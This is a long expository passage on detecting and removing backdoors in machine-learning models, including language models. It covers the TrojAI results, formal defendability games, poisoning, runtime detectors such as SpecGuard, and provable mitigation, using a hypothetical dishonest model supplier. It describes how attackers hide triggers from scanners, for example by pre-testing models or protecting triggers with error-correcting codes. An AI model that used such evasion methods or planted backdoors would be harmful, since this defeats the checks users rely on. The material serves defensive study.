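IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, studied this question for several years in a programme called TrojAI, which began work in 2020. Research teams submitted detectors, and test teams ran them on models the research teams had not seen. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) hosted the public leaderboard and supplied one of the test teams.

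*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) compares two approaches to detecting backdoors. Analysing the weights is fast and works best on small models when the defender has reference models to compare against, but it does much worse on large ones. Trigger inversion, which searches for an input that sets off the hidden behaviour, takes far more computing power and was arguably the most successful method in the competition. Methods that worked on images often failed on text, and adapting them took a lot of work.

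Reese and colleagues call traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible for large language models, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger may be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation. Accidental triggers also make it harder to tell a flawed model from a sabotaged one. Even after someone finds and treats a backdoor, defenders "cannot be certain that the model is completely clean". The teams met these practical limits while searching for ordinary backdoors, which don't rely on cryptography. Reese and colleagues advise organisations to test models before using them in critical systems, and also to check where the models came from, filter inputs and monitor behaviour afterwards.

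### What a passed scan is worth

Suppose a repository holds 10,000 models and 100 of them have backdoors, 80 ordinary and 20 undetectable. A scanner catches 95% of the ordinary ones and never raises a false alarm, so it flags 76 models. The other 9,924 pass, including four with ordinary backdoors that the scanner missed and the 20 with undetectable ones. The chance that a passed model has a backdoor is therefore 24 in 9,924, or about 0.24%, compared with 1% before the scan.

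The result depends heavily on the share of undetectable backdoors:

| Share of backdoors that are undetectable | Chance that a passed model is backdoored |
|---|---|
| none | 0.05% |
| one in five | 0.24% |
| half | 0.53% |
| all | 1% |

If every backdoor is undetectable, passing a scan doesn't change the chance that a model has one. If one in five is undetectable, switching to a perfect scanner for ordinary backdoors would lower the chance after a pass only from 0.24% to 0.20%, and running any number of different scanners would not lower it further. With the Microsoft scanner's 87.8% detection rate, the chance would be 0.30%.

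The starting figure of 1% is an assumption, since nobody knows how many published models have backdoors. But in the one-in-five case, passing the scan divides the odds of a backdoor by about four, whatever the starting figure. If the client first put the chance at 10%, a pass would lower it to about 2.6%.

False alarms affect what a failed scan means much more than what a passed scan means. Suppose a scanner has the image-generator scanner's rates, 96.55% detection and 10.95% false alarms, and flags undetectable backdoors as often as it flags clean models. A passed model then has a 0.23% chance of being backdoored, almost the same as before. But only about 79 of the roughly 1,160 flagged models have backdoors, so Snoogle could correctly point out that 93% of flagged models are clean.

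For this calculation, it doesn't matter why a scanner misses a backdoor. The 18 models triggered by a task instead of a phrase scored no higher than clean ones, so for that scanner they count with the 20 undetectable models. A later scanner may detect those 18, but if the proofs' assumptions hold, none will detect the other 20.

The share of undetectable backdoors isn't fixed either, because attackers choose their methods. If a repository announces that it scans every upload with a particular tool, attackers can run the tool first and upload only models that pass. The published detection rates come from backdoors that researchers planted for testing. These rates may be a fair guide to careless attackers, but a client who worries about a competent attacker like Snoogle should expect a pass to mean less than the table suggests for the share they assumed.

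## Can a defender catch the trigger when it arrives?

A client who learns little from scanning a whole model can still check each input as it arrives. Snoogle's backdoor does nothing until a customer submits a triggered application, and the bank then has an actual trigger, which no inspector of the finished model had. The 2022 proofs concern an inspector who must judge a model without being given any particular input, so they don't rule out telling a triggered application from an ordinary one. For example, no efficient inspector can produce a triggered input for the signature backdoor, but a bank that has found the verification key can recognise one immediately.

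Judging a whole network is also hard for reasons unrelated to cryptography. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) considers whether a given ReLU network has a patch that forces a chosen class, whatever the rest of the picture shows, and proves this problem complete for a complexity class believed to be harder than NP. Someone who guessed the right patch would still have to confirm that it works on every possible picture. This result is about the hardest networks, and many real ones may be easier. Someone judging a single picture avoids that search, but still has to work out what a clean network would have answered.

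### The game

Christiano and colleagues study this problem as a game between an attacker and a defender. They fix a class F of functions that answer 0 or 1 on inputs of n bits, such as all networks of a certain shape. The game goes as follows:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, picks a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from F.
2. Chance draws the trigger x* from D.
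3. The attacker sees x* and picks a backdoored function f* from F. It must disagree with f on x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. A coin flip decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input x, or f* with the trigger x*.
5. The defender accepts or rejects.

The defender wins if it accepts f with x, if it rejects f* with x*, or if the attacker's f* breaks the rules. It has the full description of the function it received and can draw any number of inputs from D, labelled by that function. If it received f*, it never sees f's labels. The class F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. A defender can win half the time by flipping a coin, so only a confidence above 1/2 is useful.

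### Why chance has to draw the trigger

If the attacker could choose the trigger, it could take two functions that agree almost everywhere, use an input where they differ as the trigger, and flip a coin to decide which function to call the original. The defender would have no way to tell which function was the original.

The attacker must also choose f before seeing the trigger. Christiano and colleagues show why with the class of functions that answer 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others. Suppose there are about a million equally likely inputs, each 20 bits long. The attacker chooses f and then learns the trigger x*, on which f almost certainly answers 0. The only f* in the class that disagrees with f on x* is the function that answers 1 there. The defender can therefore almost always win by rejecting whenever the function answers 1 on the given input.

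Now suppose the attacker sees x* first. It can choose an f that answers 1 only on x* and an f* that answers 1 only on some other random input, so the function labelled backdoored is in effect the one with the backdoor removed. The two functions differ on just two inputs in a million. Whichever way the coin lands, the defender receives a function with one random special input, and an unrelated random input on which that function answers 0. The defender can't tell the two cases apart, so it wins only half the time.

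Real attackers choose their triggers, so the random-trigger assumption fits some attacks better than others. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways a dishonest supplier could abuse a model that screens tax returns. It could keep a secret list of people whose returns always pass, or sell small changes that make any return pass. The assumption fits the secret list fairly well, since the supplier doesn't write those people's returns. It fits the second abuse, which is Snoogle's profile-cleaning service, much less well. Snoogle rewrites each application, and the rewritten version is no longer a random draw from the population, so the guarantees below don't cover it.

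Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues reverse these roles in their own setting, where the attacker chooses the input and nature chooses the distribution. Their defender can only query the model, while the defender in the game can read all of it. But the game assumes that the correct labels follow some function in F exactly, and in effect requires the defender to work out what f would have answered on x*. Their setting allows noisy labels and requires only an answer that is accurate on average and doesn't depend on whether there was a backdoor.

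### Relearning the function and taking a vote

The defender can't see f, but if it received f*, the two functions agree on all but a fraction ε of inputs. It can therefore learn a new function from random examples, most of which have f's labels, and check the new function's output on the suspicious input.

How many examples this takes depends on the class's Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A class shatters a set of points if its functions can produce every possible labelling of those points with 0s and 1s, and the VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. For example, the functions on a line that give 1 above some cut-off and 0 below it have VC dimension 1, because a single point can get either label, but no cut-off gives 1 to the lower of two points and 0 to the higher. For neural networks, the VC dimension is roughly the number of weights, according to the Alignment Research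 Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a post that accompanied the paper.

Christiano and colleagues prove that, without limits on computing power, the best defender for a class of VC dimension d loses with probability between (d − 1)ε/2 and 15dε, where both bounds are capped at the 1/2 that guessing gives. Defence therefore works if ε is much smaller than 1/d, and otherwise fails.

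The attacker's half of the proof uses d points that the class shatters. The attacker gives all but one of these points probability ε each, puts the remaining probability on the last one, and labels the low-probability points at random. If the trigger is one of the low-probability points, the attacker flips its label. The labels are just as random after the flip, so the defender can only guess whether a label was flipped.

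The defender uses a prediction method that Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth published in 1994. Given m − 1 labelled examples, the method predicts the label of one more random input and is wrong with probability at most d/m. The defender sets m to about 1/(5ε), draws that many examples labelled by the function it received, and uses the method to predict the answer on the suspicious input. It repeats this with fresh examples for many rounds and rejects the input if more than half the predictions differ from the function's actual answer.

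Suppose d is 1,000 and the attacker has changed one input in a million. Then m is about 200,000, and the method mispredicts at most 0.5% of the time. If the function is the original, the vote raises a false alarm only when more than half the rounds mispredict. Because the error rate averages at most 0.5% over ordinary inputs, at most 1% of them can have an error rate above 50% and cause a false alarm.

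If the function is backdoored, a round can go wrong in two ways. Its examples may include a changed input, which happens in at most a fifth of rounds. With 2,000 rounds, the chance that this affects a quarter of them or more is below 0.005%. The method may also mispredict even though all its examples are sound, and this spoils a quarter of the rounds or more for at most 2% of triggers. The defender loses about 1.5% of games on average. If the attacker has changed one input in 100,000, the defender can use only a tenth as many examples, and the bound is ten times worse:

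| Share of inputs changed | Examples per round | False alarms, at most | Missed triggers, at most | Games lost, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 1% | 2% | 1.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 20,000 | 10% | 20% | 15% |

At one in 30,000, the guarantee is no better than a coin flip. Using more examples in a round makes the prediction more accurate, but it also makes the round more likely to include a changed input. Voting reduces only the harm from changed inputs, because every round may mispredict on the same unusual input.

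For a network with ten million weights, if we take d to be ten million, the bound gives assurance only if the attacker has changed the network's output on fewer than about one input in 300 million. A cryptographic trigger is far rarer than that, so the rarity that hides Snoogle's trigger from accuracy tests helps the defender here, provided the trigger is drawn at random. But to limit losses to 1.5%, each round would need about two billion examples. The Alignment Research Center post acknowledges that such bounds are notoriously weak for neural networks, but adds that the defence uses learning, so it should benefit whenever networks learn from fewer examples than theory predicts.

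Christiano and colleagues also describe a defence without relearning. The defender picks one function at random from the class, strongly favouring those close to the function it received, and rejects the suspicious input if the two functions disagree on it. The guarantee is worse only by a logarithmic factor. They suggest approximating this defence by adding random noise to the network's weights, which would take much less computation than training thousands of new networks.

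### What the bank learns from an accepted application

Runtime detection restores the narrowest of the three claims that "this model is clean" can express, that this particular input is not a trigger. That claim can still be strong. Suppose the bank receives 100,000 applications a year, ten of them triggered, and its defence has the error rates in the first row of the table. It would miss at most 0.2 triggers on average, so an accepted application would have about a one in 500,000 chance of being triggered, compared with one in 10,000 before the check. It would also raise up to 1,000 false alarms for the ten real triggers. A 1% false-alarm rate looks less serious in the game than it is for a bank because half the cases in the game are triggers.

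### Defenders with limited time

The 1994 prediction method takes exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues call a class efficiently defendable if some method achieves confidence 1 − δ in time polynomial in n and 1/δ whenever ε is smaller than the reciprocal of some fixed polynomial.

They connect this to PAC (probably approximately correct) learning, a standard notion of learning that Valiant introduced in 1984. A class of functions is efficiently PAC learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can take random examples labelled by any function in the class and, with high probability, return a function that is wrong on only a small fraction of inputs. The algorithm must work for every distribution of inputs.

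Every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable. The defender runs the same vote but uses the PAC learner to make each prediction. For 99% confidence, the proof sets both the learner's error rate and its chance of failing to about 0.08%, and uses 922 votes.

The converse is false, at least in the random-oracle model, where all programs can consult the same table of coin flips. Christiano and colleagues take 2ⁿ functions, each of which reads its answers from a different part of the table. Any two of them differ on about half of all inputs, so no f* nearly agrees with f, and the defender wins by always accepting. But no efficient algorithm can learn these functions, because seeing one part of the table doesn't help predict the rest.

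They also give a version in which each function has one special input with its own answer, since the attacker has no valid backdoor to plant in the example above. The attacker can plant a backdoor at the special input, but the defender can find that input by reading the function's description. They conjecture that an ordinary pseudorandom function could replace the imaginary table. They admit that the example is contrived, and finding a natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable is still an open problem.

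### Circuits that no efficient defender can protect

If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, there is no efficient defence for the class of all polynomial-size Boolean circuits. The proof uses a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look like coin flips to anyone without its key K. The function is puncturable, which means the owner of K can make a second, punctured key that gives the right output on every input except one. Someone with only the punctured key can't efficiently tell the missing output from a coin flip.

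The attacker's original f is an obfuscated circuit that computes the pseudorandom function. After seeing x*, the attacker builds f* by obfuscating a circuit that contains the key punctured at x* and the wrong answer for x*. The two functions differ on only one of the 2ⁿ inputs. Christiano and colleagues then show that the defender can't tell its two cases apart, by moving from one to the other in three steps:

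- **From f with a random x to f with x*.** The attacker chose f before chance drew x*, so x* is just another random input, and the two pairs have exactly the same distribution.
- **From f with x* to an intermediate circuit with x*.** The intermediate circuit contains the punctured key and the correct answer for x*. It behaves exactly like f on every input, so obfuscation hides the change, provided that the attacker pads the circuits to the same size.
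- **From the intermediate circuit to f*.** Only the stored answer changes, from right to wrong. A defender who noticed would be able to tell the missing answer from a coin flip using only the punctured key.

An efficient defender who could tell the two ends apart would have to detect at least one of these steps, so no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing.

A defender with unlimited computing power would nearly always win the same game, because the VC dimension of these circuits grows only polynomially with n while ε shrinks exponentially. A defender with the unpunctured key could also win, by computing the correct answer for x* and comparing it with the circuit's output.

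Circuits can express roughly what neural networks can, so no single efficient method can protect every network. But the f in this proof is an obfuscated function with random-looking answers, unlike a classifier a bank would use to assess loans. The theorem doesn't show whether an efficient defence exists for the kinds of classifier people train in practice.

### Checking the path through a decision tree

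The voting defence uses the function only as a source of labelled examples. For decision trees, Christiano and colleagues found a much faster defence that looks only at how the tree handles the suspicious input. A decision tree tests one bit of the input at a time and moves left or right depending on the result, until it reaches a leaf containing the answer. The defender follows this path, counts how many different bits the tree tested, and rejects the input if there were too many. This takes about as long as running the tree once.

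The proof assumes that all inputs are equally likely, so a leaf whose path tests k different bits receives a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of them. Suppose the tree has at most 1,000 leaves and the defender wants 99% confidence. The defender then rejects any input whose leaf receives less than one input in 100,000, which means the leaf's path tests at least 17 bits. There are at most 1,000 such leaves, so false alarms occur on at most 1% of inputs.

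The method catches triggers because a rare trigger requires a long path in at least one of the two trees. Any input that matches x* on every bit that f or f* tests when given x* reaches the same leaves as x* in both trees, so f and f* disagree on that input too. If the attacker may change the output on only one input in ten billion, the two paths must together test at least 34 bits. With 99% probability, the path in f tests at most 16, because x* was drawn at random after the attacker had fixed f. The path in f* must then test at least 18, and the defender rejects.

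Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic, because it uses the mechanism by which the function reaches its answer. One might try to extend it to Boolean formulas by looking at the values entering each AND or OR gate, and raising an alarm if any gate receives a combination that random inputs rarely produce. Thomas Read found a counterexample. With four input bits, the original is f = x₄ AND x₃, and the backdoored version is

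f* = (((x₁ OR (x₄ AND x₂)) AND x₂) OR (x₄ AND x₃)) AND x₃.

Multiplying this out gives (x₁ AND x₂ AND x₃) OR (x₄ AND x₃), so the two formulas disagree only on the input 1110. The same pattern works for any number of bits. With 30, the formulas disagree on about one input in a billion, yet every gate in f* still receives every combination of values at least one time in eight. On the trigger, the running result stays at 1 while the last bit is 0. That combination is rare, but no single gate receives both values.

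In the multiplied-out version, the part that ANDs together all the bits but the last is 1 only on the trigger and one other input, so a defender would easily notice it. A mechanistic defence for formulas may therefore have to rewrite them first. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether any efficient defence exists for polynomial-size formulas, or equivalently for circuits whose depth grows only logarithmically with n. Under a standard assumption about the difficulty of extracting discrete cube roots, no efficient algorithm can learn this class. An efficient defence would therefore make it the natural example they are looking for of a class that can be efficiently defended but not efficiently learned.

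Later experiments on neural networks also look for unusual computation during a single run. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) applies outlier detection to language models, partly using estimates of how much internal components contribute to an answer. Unlike most backdoor detectors, its methods don't assume that a rare word or pattern in the input causes the bad behaviour. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) has the same aim and uses backdoors as a test case. Neither approach has a guarantee like the one for decision trees.

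### Backdoors that enter only through the training data

The impossibility result for circuits assumes the attacker can choose f* freely, but many real attackers can only slip mislabelled examples into someone else's training data. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) shows that this restriction removes the cryptographic obstacle.

The argument treats the attack as a learning algorithm. Training starts from examples labelled according to the attacker's secret rule for what counts as a trigger, and ends with a model that behaves badly on new triggers and normally on other inputs. A defender who ran the same training on a similar set of labelled examples, of the same size, would get a model that applies the rule just as accurately. So a defender can learn any rule that this kind of attack can install, and poisoned labels can't install a rule that no efficient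 algorithm can learn.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1023. Under the first rule, a list was a trigger if the number in a secret position was at least 512. Under the second, the attacker multiplied each number by its own secret weight, added the results, and checked whether the remainder after division by 1024 was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attacked models classified new lists under the first rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and defenders who trained on the same number of examples reached 85% to 93%. Under the second rule, both did no better than chance.

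The attacked models did recognise 82% to 87% of the weighted-sum examples they had trained on. An attacker willing to reuse those triggers might still have a working backdoor, though this isn't success under the theorem because the model hasn't learned the rule. Sixteen weights are also too few to make the lattice problem behind the weighted-sum rule cryptographically hard. Kaneko explains that the experiment relies instead on the rule being hard to learn by gradient descent.

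It is generous to assume that the defender has labelled examples, because the bank may have seen few triggers or none. Kaneko treats getting these examples as a separate problem and tests one solution for rules that require several phrases to appear together. Piccolo, a trigger scanner, proposed likely triggers, and the backdoored model's responses supplied the labels. When the rule used one or two phrases, defenders needed no more examples than if they had known the true labels. With three to eight phrases, they typically needed about three times as many. With ten, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples.

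The result doesn't cover Snoogle, which controls the whole training process and can tamper with the random draws or the weights. Kaneko also excludes attackers who design the poisoned inputs around a secret key.

### Comparing the model with another one as it runs

Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, give formal evidence that a defender can benefit from computing after the input arrives. They construct a task on which any model published in advance can be attacked, even if the defender used its whole budget on training. A defender with a similar training budget can resist if it does extra computation, about the square root of that budget, after seeing the attacker's input. The task is artificial and relies on several strong cryptographic tools. The defender also trains its own model, so the attack uses adversarial inputs, not a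 planted backdoor.

Defences that see only the input text are weaker. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient outside filter can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones for some language models.

*SpecGuard* (2026) is a practical relative of the voting defence. Some services speed up a large language model by having a small draft model propose the next few words, which the large model accepts or rejects. The large model rejects more proposals when a trigger makes it produce something unexpected, and SpecGuard then raises an alarm. In the main experiments, at most 0.3% of triggered queries looked normal by this measure, because the backdoors nearly always fired. Most false alarms came from ordinary queries on which the draft model predicted badly.

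The detector can miss an attack completely if the draft model has learned the same backdoor, because the two models then agree on the malicious answer. The voting defence avoids this by training its comparison models on samples in which changed inputs are rare. SpecGuard depends on a draft model that the attacker hasn't touched, and a client who downloads both models from the same publisher may not have one.

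## Can a backdoor be removed without being found?

The voting defence and SpecGuard both have to decide whether an input is a trigger. A defender could instead use mitigation, which means changing how it gets answers from the model so that any trigger stops working and little changes if there is none. A co-author of the 2022 paper, Or Zamir, compared this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none. Further training is an obvious method, but signature checks can survive it, so theorists have looked for methods that come with a proof.

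### Averaging over noisy copies

Goldwasser and colleagues analysed one such method, smoothing, in 2022. The bank adds random noise to several copies of an application, runs the classifier on each copy and averages the outputs. Cohen and colleagues had proposed a similar defence against adversarial examples in 2019.

A trigger works because a small change to the input makes the answer jump. Averaging the answers over noisy copies of the input removes these jumps, because two nearby inputs have almost the same distribution of noisy copies. Suppose the answers are +1 and −1, and the noise in each coordinate is normal with standard deviation σ. The averages at two inputs a distance t apart differ by at most about 0.8·t/σ, however the attacker built the classifier. If σ is four times t, the gap is at most 0.2.

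The 2022 theorem shows, without any assumptions, that the smoothed classifier gives nearly equal outputs on nearby inputs. It also shows that the smoothed classifier is almost as close to the true answers as the original, with an extra error that grows with σ. This second result assumes that the true answers and the distribution of inputs vary smoothly, but the bank can also check it by measuring the smoothed classifier's accuracy on held-out data. Smoothing takes only a constant number of queries per application.

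To choose σ, the bank needs an upper limit on the size of the trigger. One of the cosine keys described earlier moves an input of a million numbers by a distance of 20. The bound above would require noise with σ = 80 in every coordinate, which would obscure a picture whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Much less noise might break a particular trigger in practice. In the signature backdoor, for example, a single wrong bit makes the signature invalid, so slight noise in the last digits of the pixel values is enough.

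But Goldwasser and colleagues point out that if Snoogle expects noise, it could protect the signature with an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy so that a message survives some damage. The simplest code repeats each bit and takes a majority vote. With 101 copies of each bit, a 512-bit signature takes up about a third of the colour values in a 224 × 224 picture. If noise corrupts each copy with probability one in four, the check still recovers the whole signature more than 99.9% of the time. Snoogle has to change more of the picture, but the bank also has to add more noise to neutralise the trigger. In the extreme case, that much noise would make the classifier useless on ordinary inputs.

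Smoothing also does nothing against an attacker who corrupts a whole neighbourhood of inputs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues explain that smoothing relies on the model being right at most points close to the input. If Snoogle wants one customer approved, it can make the classifier approve every application that resembles that customer's. The noisy copies of the application then all get the same wrong answer, and the classifier's overall accuracy hardly changes. According to Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, an attacker can do this even when the trainer is honest, by poisoning the training data.

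### Asking about random inputs instead

One method for removing a backdoor without finding it queries the model on inputs where the attacker had no reason to corrupt its answers. The method comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct their own errors. Some problems are randomly self-reducible, meaning that the answer for any particular input can be computed from the answers for random inputs.

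Their example is a program P that adds and subtracts modulo n, keeping only the remainder after division by n. It gives wrong answers on a randomly scattered 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user draws a random number u and calculates

C(x, +, y) = P(P(x, +, u), +, P(y, −, u)).

With n = 100, x = 37, y = 85 and u = 60, the inner calls should return 97 and 25, and the outer call should return 22, which is 37 + 85 with the hundred dropped. All three calls succeed with probability 0.85³, or about 61%, so one attempt is less reliable than calling P directly. But the user can try again with a fresh u, whereas calling P again on the same input repeats any wrong answer. A majority vote over 101 attempts is wrong about 1% of the time, and a vote over 501 attempts less than once in a million, even though the user never finds out which inputs P gets wrong.

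The example works because the errors fall at random, but an attacker wouldn't scatter them. Snoogle could make P wrong on every sum whose first number is 37, which is only 1% of all sums when n = 100. P(37, +, u) would then fail for every u, so voting wouldn't help. The user can avoid this by disguising both numbers with random u and v. They ask P for (x + u) + (y + v) and for u + v, then subtract the second answer from the first. Each question on its own is now a uniformly random pair, so if P is wrong on 15% of pairs, both answers are right at least 70% of the time, no matter which pairs Snoogle chose.

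### What counts as removal

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe a backdoor broadly. Many models are accurate enough to satisfy a client, and a dishonest supplier picks one of them for its own purposes. Removing the backdoor means taking away the supplier's influence over that choice.

Canonicalisation is a way to remove a backdoor without finding it. For each distribution of labelled data, the defender fixes a canonical distribution of models, such as the one its own honest training would produce. The mitigation algorithm may query the supplied model and, if it needs to, draw some correctly labelled examples. It is secure if, for every supplied model with error at most ε₀, its output has error at most ε₁ and is essentially the same as a draw from the canonical distribution. Backdoored and honest models with error at most ε₀ therefore lead to essentially the same result.

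This restores the claim that nobody planted anything in the model now in use, but not the claim that no input triggers bad behaviour. The canonical model only has to be accurate on average, so it may still make natural mistakes, though Snoogle had no part in choosing them.

The guarantee requires that the supplied model be accurate and that the data belong to a suitable family. The bank can check the model's accuracy on a modest number of labelled examples, but in general it has to trust that the data qualify. The guarantee requires no assumptions about the supplier.

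Mitigation must also use fewer resources than training a new model, since otherwise the bank could discard Snoogle's classifier and train its own. A global mitigator returns a whole clean model, while a local mitigator returns only the clean model's answer on one input, which can take far fewer resources.

### Removing a backdoor from a function of bits

The global method applies when the inputs are uniformly random strings of n signs (+1 or −1). Every function of such strings is a weighted sum of products of signs. For example, the majority of three signs is

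½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

The weights are called Fourier coefficients. A function is τ-heavy if every coefficient is either zero or at least τ in size, so the majority function is ½-heavy.

Suppose the true labels are close to a τ-heavy function. Snoogle's model is accurate, so it is close to that function too. If the function and the model each have squared error at most (τ/6)² against the true labels, their coefficients differ by at most τ/3. Products that belong in the function therefore have coefficients of magnitude at least 2τ/3 in Snoogle's model, and all other products have coefficients of magnitude at most τ/3. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm, a standard method from cryptography, finds the large coefficients by querying the model.

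The mitigator then discards Snoogle's coefficients, keeps only the list of products, and estimates new coefficients from its own labelled examples. Every sufficiently accurate model gives the same list, so nothing Snoogle chose survives in the result. The total variation distance between the resulting model's distribution and the canonical distribution is negligible.

This is useful for decision trees of depth at most log₂ n. Their coefficients are at least 2/n, and the mitigator runs in polynomial time. The best-known general method of learning such functions from random examples takes time around n^(log n), which is about 10³⁰ for n = 1,000. Researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time method exists.

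The accuracy requirement is strict, though. For yes-or-no answers, the theorem needs an error rate of at most (τ/12)². With n = 100 and τ = 2/n, that is at most one mistake in 360,000 inputs, and the true labels must be equally close to a τ-heavy function. A loan classifier with 97% accuracy would not qualify. The theorem also assumes uniformly random inputs, which loan applications are not.

### Removing a backdoor from a formula

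The local methods apply when the answer is a number, such as a risk score, and the true answer is close to a linear function of n numbers. They also require the inputs to be spread evenly over a bounded convex region.

The trick used for addition fails here. It would get the answer at x* by querying a random point u and the point x* − u, then adding the results. But the position of x* − u depends on x*, which the attacker chose, so x* − u may lie outside the region.

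Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues instead draw a point x uniformly at random from the region and follow the straight line from x* through x to the region's edge. They choose a second point x′ on that line so that x′, taken alone, is also uniformly distributed over the region. Since Snoogle can have corrupted only a small fraction of the region, the model's outputs at x and x′ are probably both good. A linear function changes at a constant rate along any line, so its values at x and x′ determine its value at x*. The mitigator repeats this with fresh points and takes the median of the results.

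Choosing x′ takes some care. In a 100-dimensional ball centred on x*, nearly all the volume is near the edge. The region within half the radius contains only about one part in 10³⁰ of the volume, but a point picked evenly along the line would fall there half the time. If x and x′ are instead drawn evenly from the ball's volume, both land near the edge, close together and far from x*. Extending a line from two nearby points magnifies any error. If the points are 98% and 99% of the way to the edge, errors of 0.001 in the model's answers can become an error of almost 0.2 at x*.

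To guarantee an error of at most δ at every x*, the theorem requires the model to be accurate to within δ/20n on most inputs. For a score to be correct to within 1 point when n = 100, the model must be accurate to within 0.0005 points on most inputs. In return, the mitigator needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries doesn't depend on n, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes a number of examples proportional to n.

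Snoogle can still influence the answer slightly by choosing where it falls within the allowed error of δ. A refined version of the defence removes any systematic bias, provided that the noise in the true labels is harmless. It estimates the bias by comparing the model's answers with some correctly labelled examples, then subtracts it. Errors then grow by a factor of roughly n^0.9 instead of n, which is about 63 instead of 100 when n = 100. Snoogle can still make the answers more variable, but it can't raise or lower a customer's expected score.

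For a polynomial of degree d, the mitigator queries the model at d + 1 points on the line and fits a one-variable polynomial through the answers. The errors can grow by a factor of order (nd²)^d. With n = 100, that is 160,000 for d = 2 and about 730 million for d = 3. Answers stored in the common 32-bit format could not be accurate enough for the guarantee to be useful at d = 3. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that a factor of n raised to a multiple of d is unavoidable in a closely related problem.

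### Where mitigation is no cheaper than starting again

Each of these results assumes something about the data, and Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that some such assumption is necessary. They consider a supplied model that gives the true label for every input. In that case, the mitigator's only advantage over someone learning from scratch is that it can choose which inputs to get labels for.

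Feldman proved in 2009 that query access gives no advantage to a learner that must work on every distribution of data. A learner without query access can collect a moderately large random sample and treat it as the full distribution. It knows every label in the sample, so it can answer its own queries. Since the sample resembles the full distribution, what it learns carries over. A general-purpose mitigator limited to queries would therefore be no more efficient than learning from scratch.

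The proof doesn't apply when the data distribution is fixed in advance, as in the results above, because a small sample looks nothing like the uniform distribution over all inputs. In some such cases, queries help enormously. For example, cryptographers believe it is infeasible to learn from noisy random examples which bits are included in an odd-or-even count, but the Goldreich–Levin algorithm does this easily with queries.

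Even with uniform inputs, though, mitigation can be pointless. Suppose the true label of each n-bit input is an independent coin flip, so that querying the model on one input reveals nothing about the label of any other. Someone who replaces the mitigator's queries with roughly twice as many random labelled examples will then do just as well on average. Christiano and colleagues used obfuscation to reach a similar conclusion about defenders who can read the whole model. The coin-flip argument needs no cryptography, but it covers only defenders who query the model.

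### How the assumptions differ from the runtime game

Christiano and colleagues and Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues worked on these problems at about the same time, and they made nearly opposite choices:

| | Runtime detection game | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the data and the true labels? | the attacker | nature |
| Who picks the suspicious input? | chance | the attacker |
| What are the true labels like? | they match a function in a known class exactly | they may be noisy |
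| What does the defender see of the model? | its full description | only its answers to queries |
| Does the defender get correctly labelled examples? | no | yes, in some methods |
| What must the defender achieve? | recognise when the answer differs from the original function's | give an accurate answer that doesn't depend on the attacker |

If the data are suitable, mitigation covers Snoogle's profile-cleaning service, however rare or well hidden the triggers are. The runtime guarantees don't cover that service, but the runtime game covers many more kinds of function than mitigation does.

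The two defences also differ in the evidence they provide. When a runtime detector catches a trigger, the bank has something to show a court, whereas mitigation gives the bank sound answers without revealing whether Snoogle cheated.

### When the defender can fix what it can't detect

*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) compares detection with mitigation. The trainer is honest and also runs the defence, so the danger is an adversarial input rather than a planted backdoor. The trainer publishes a model f, the attacker sends back a batch of inputs, and the defender responds. In detection, the defender either accepts f's answers or raises an alarm; in mitigation, it may also give its own answers. In both cases, the defender must rarely raise an alarm on ordinary inputs, and if it raises none, the answers must be mostly correct.

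A classification task has a detector exactly when it has a mitigator. A detector can serve as a mitigator by returning f's answers along with its own alarm. In the other direction, a detector can compare a mitigator's answers with f's and raise an alarm if many of them differ. Each input has only one correct label, so if the mitigator is right and f disagrees, f is wrong.

Gluch and Goldwasser explain that this does not contradict the 2024 results, which remove backdoors that nobody can detect, because the settings differ. In the 2024 setting, the model may come from a dishonest supplier. They add that with such a supplier, it is unclear whether detection and mitigation remain equivalent, even for classification.

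Comparing answers also fails when a question has many good answers, as most questions to a language model do. Two clean models will usually answer such questions differently, so a detector that compares their answers would flag almost everything.

Gluch and Goldwasser construct a task and prove that it has a mitigator but no detector. Every question has a difficulty level, and a valid answer to a question at level k is itself a question at level k + √k or higher. A trainer with K examples can answer questions up to about level K. The attacker repeatedly feeds the model's answer back to it as the next question. With K = 10,000, a few hundred rounds are enough to reach a question that the model can't answer.

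Half of all ordinary questions arrive encrypted, which hides their level, so the attacker can encrypt its hard question to keep a detector from recognizing and refusing it. No efficient detector can tell this question from an ordinary one, even with many more examples than the trainer used. A mitigator needs only about √K fresh examples, or roughly 100 here, to go the extra step and give a valid answer. Homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, lets it do this without learning the level.

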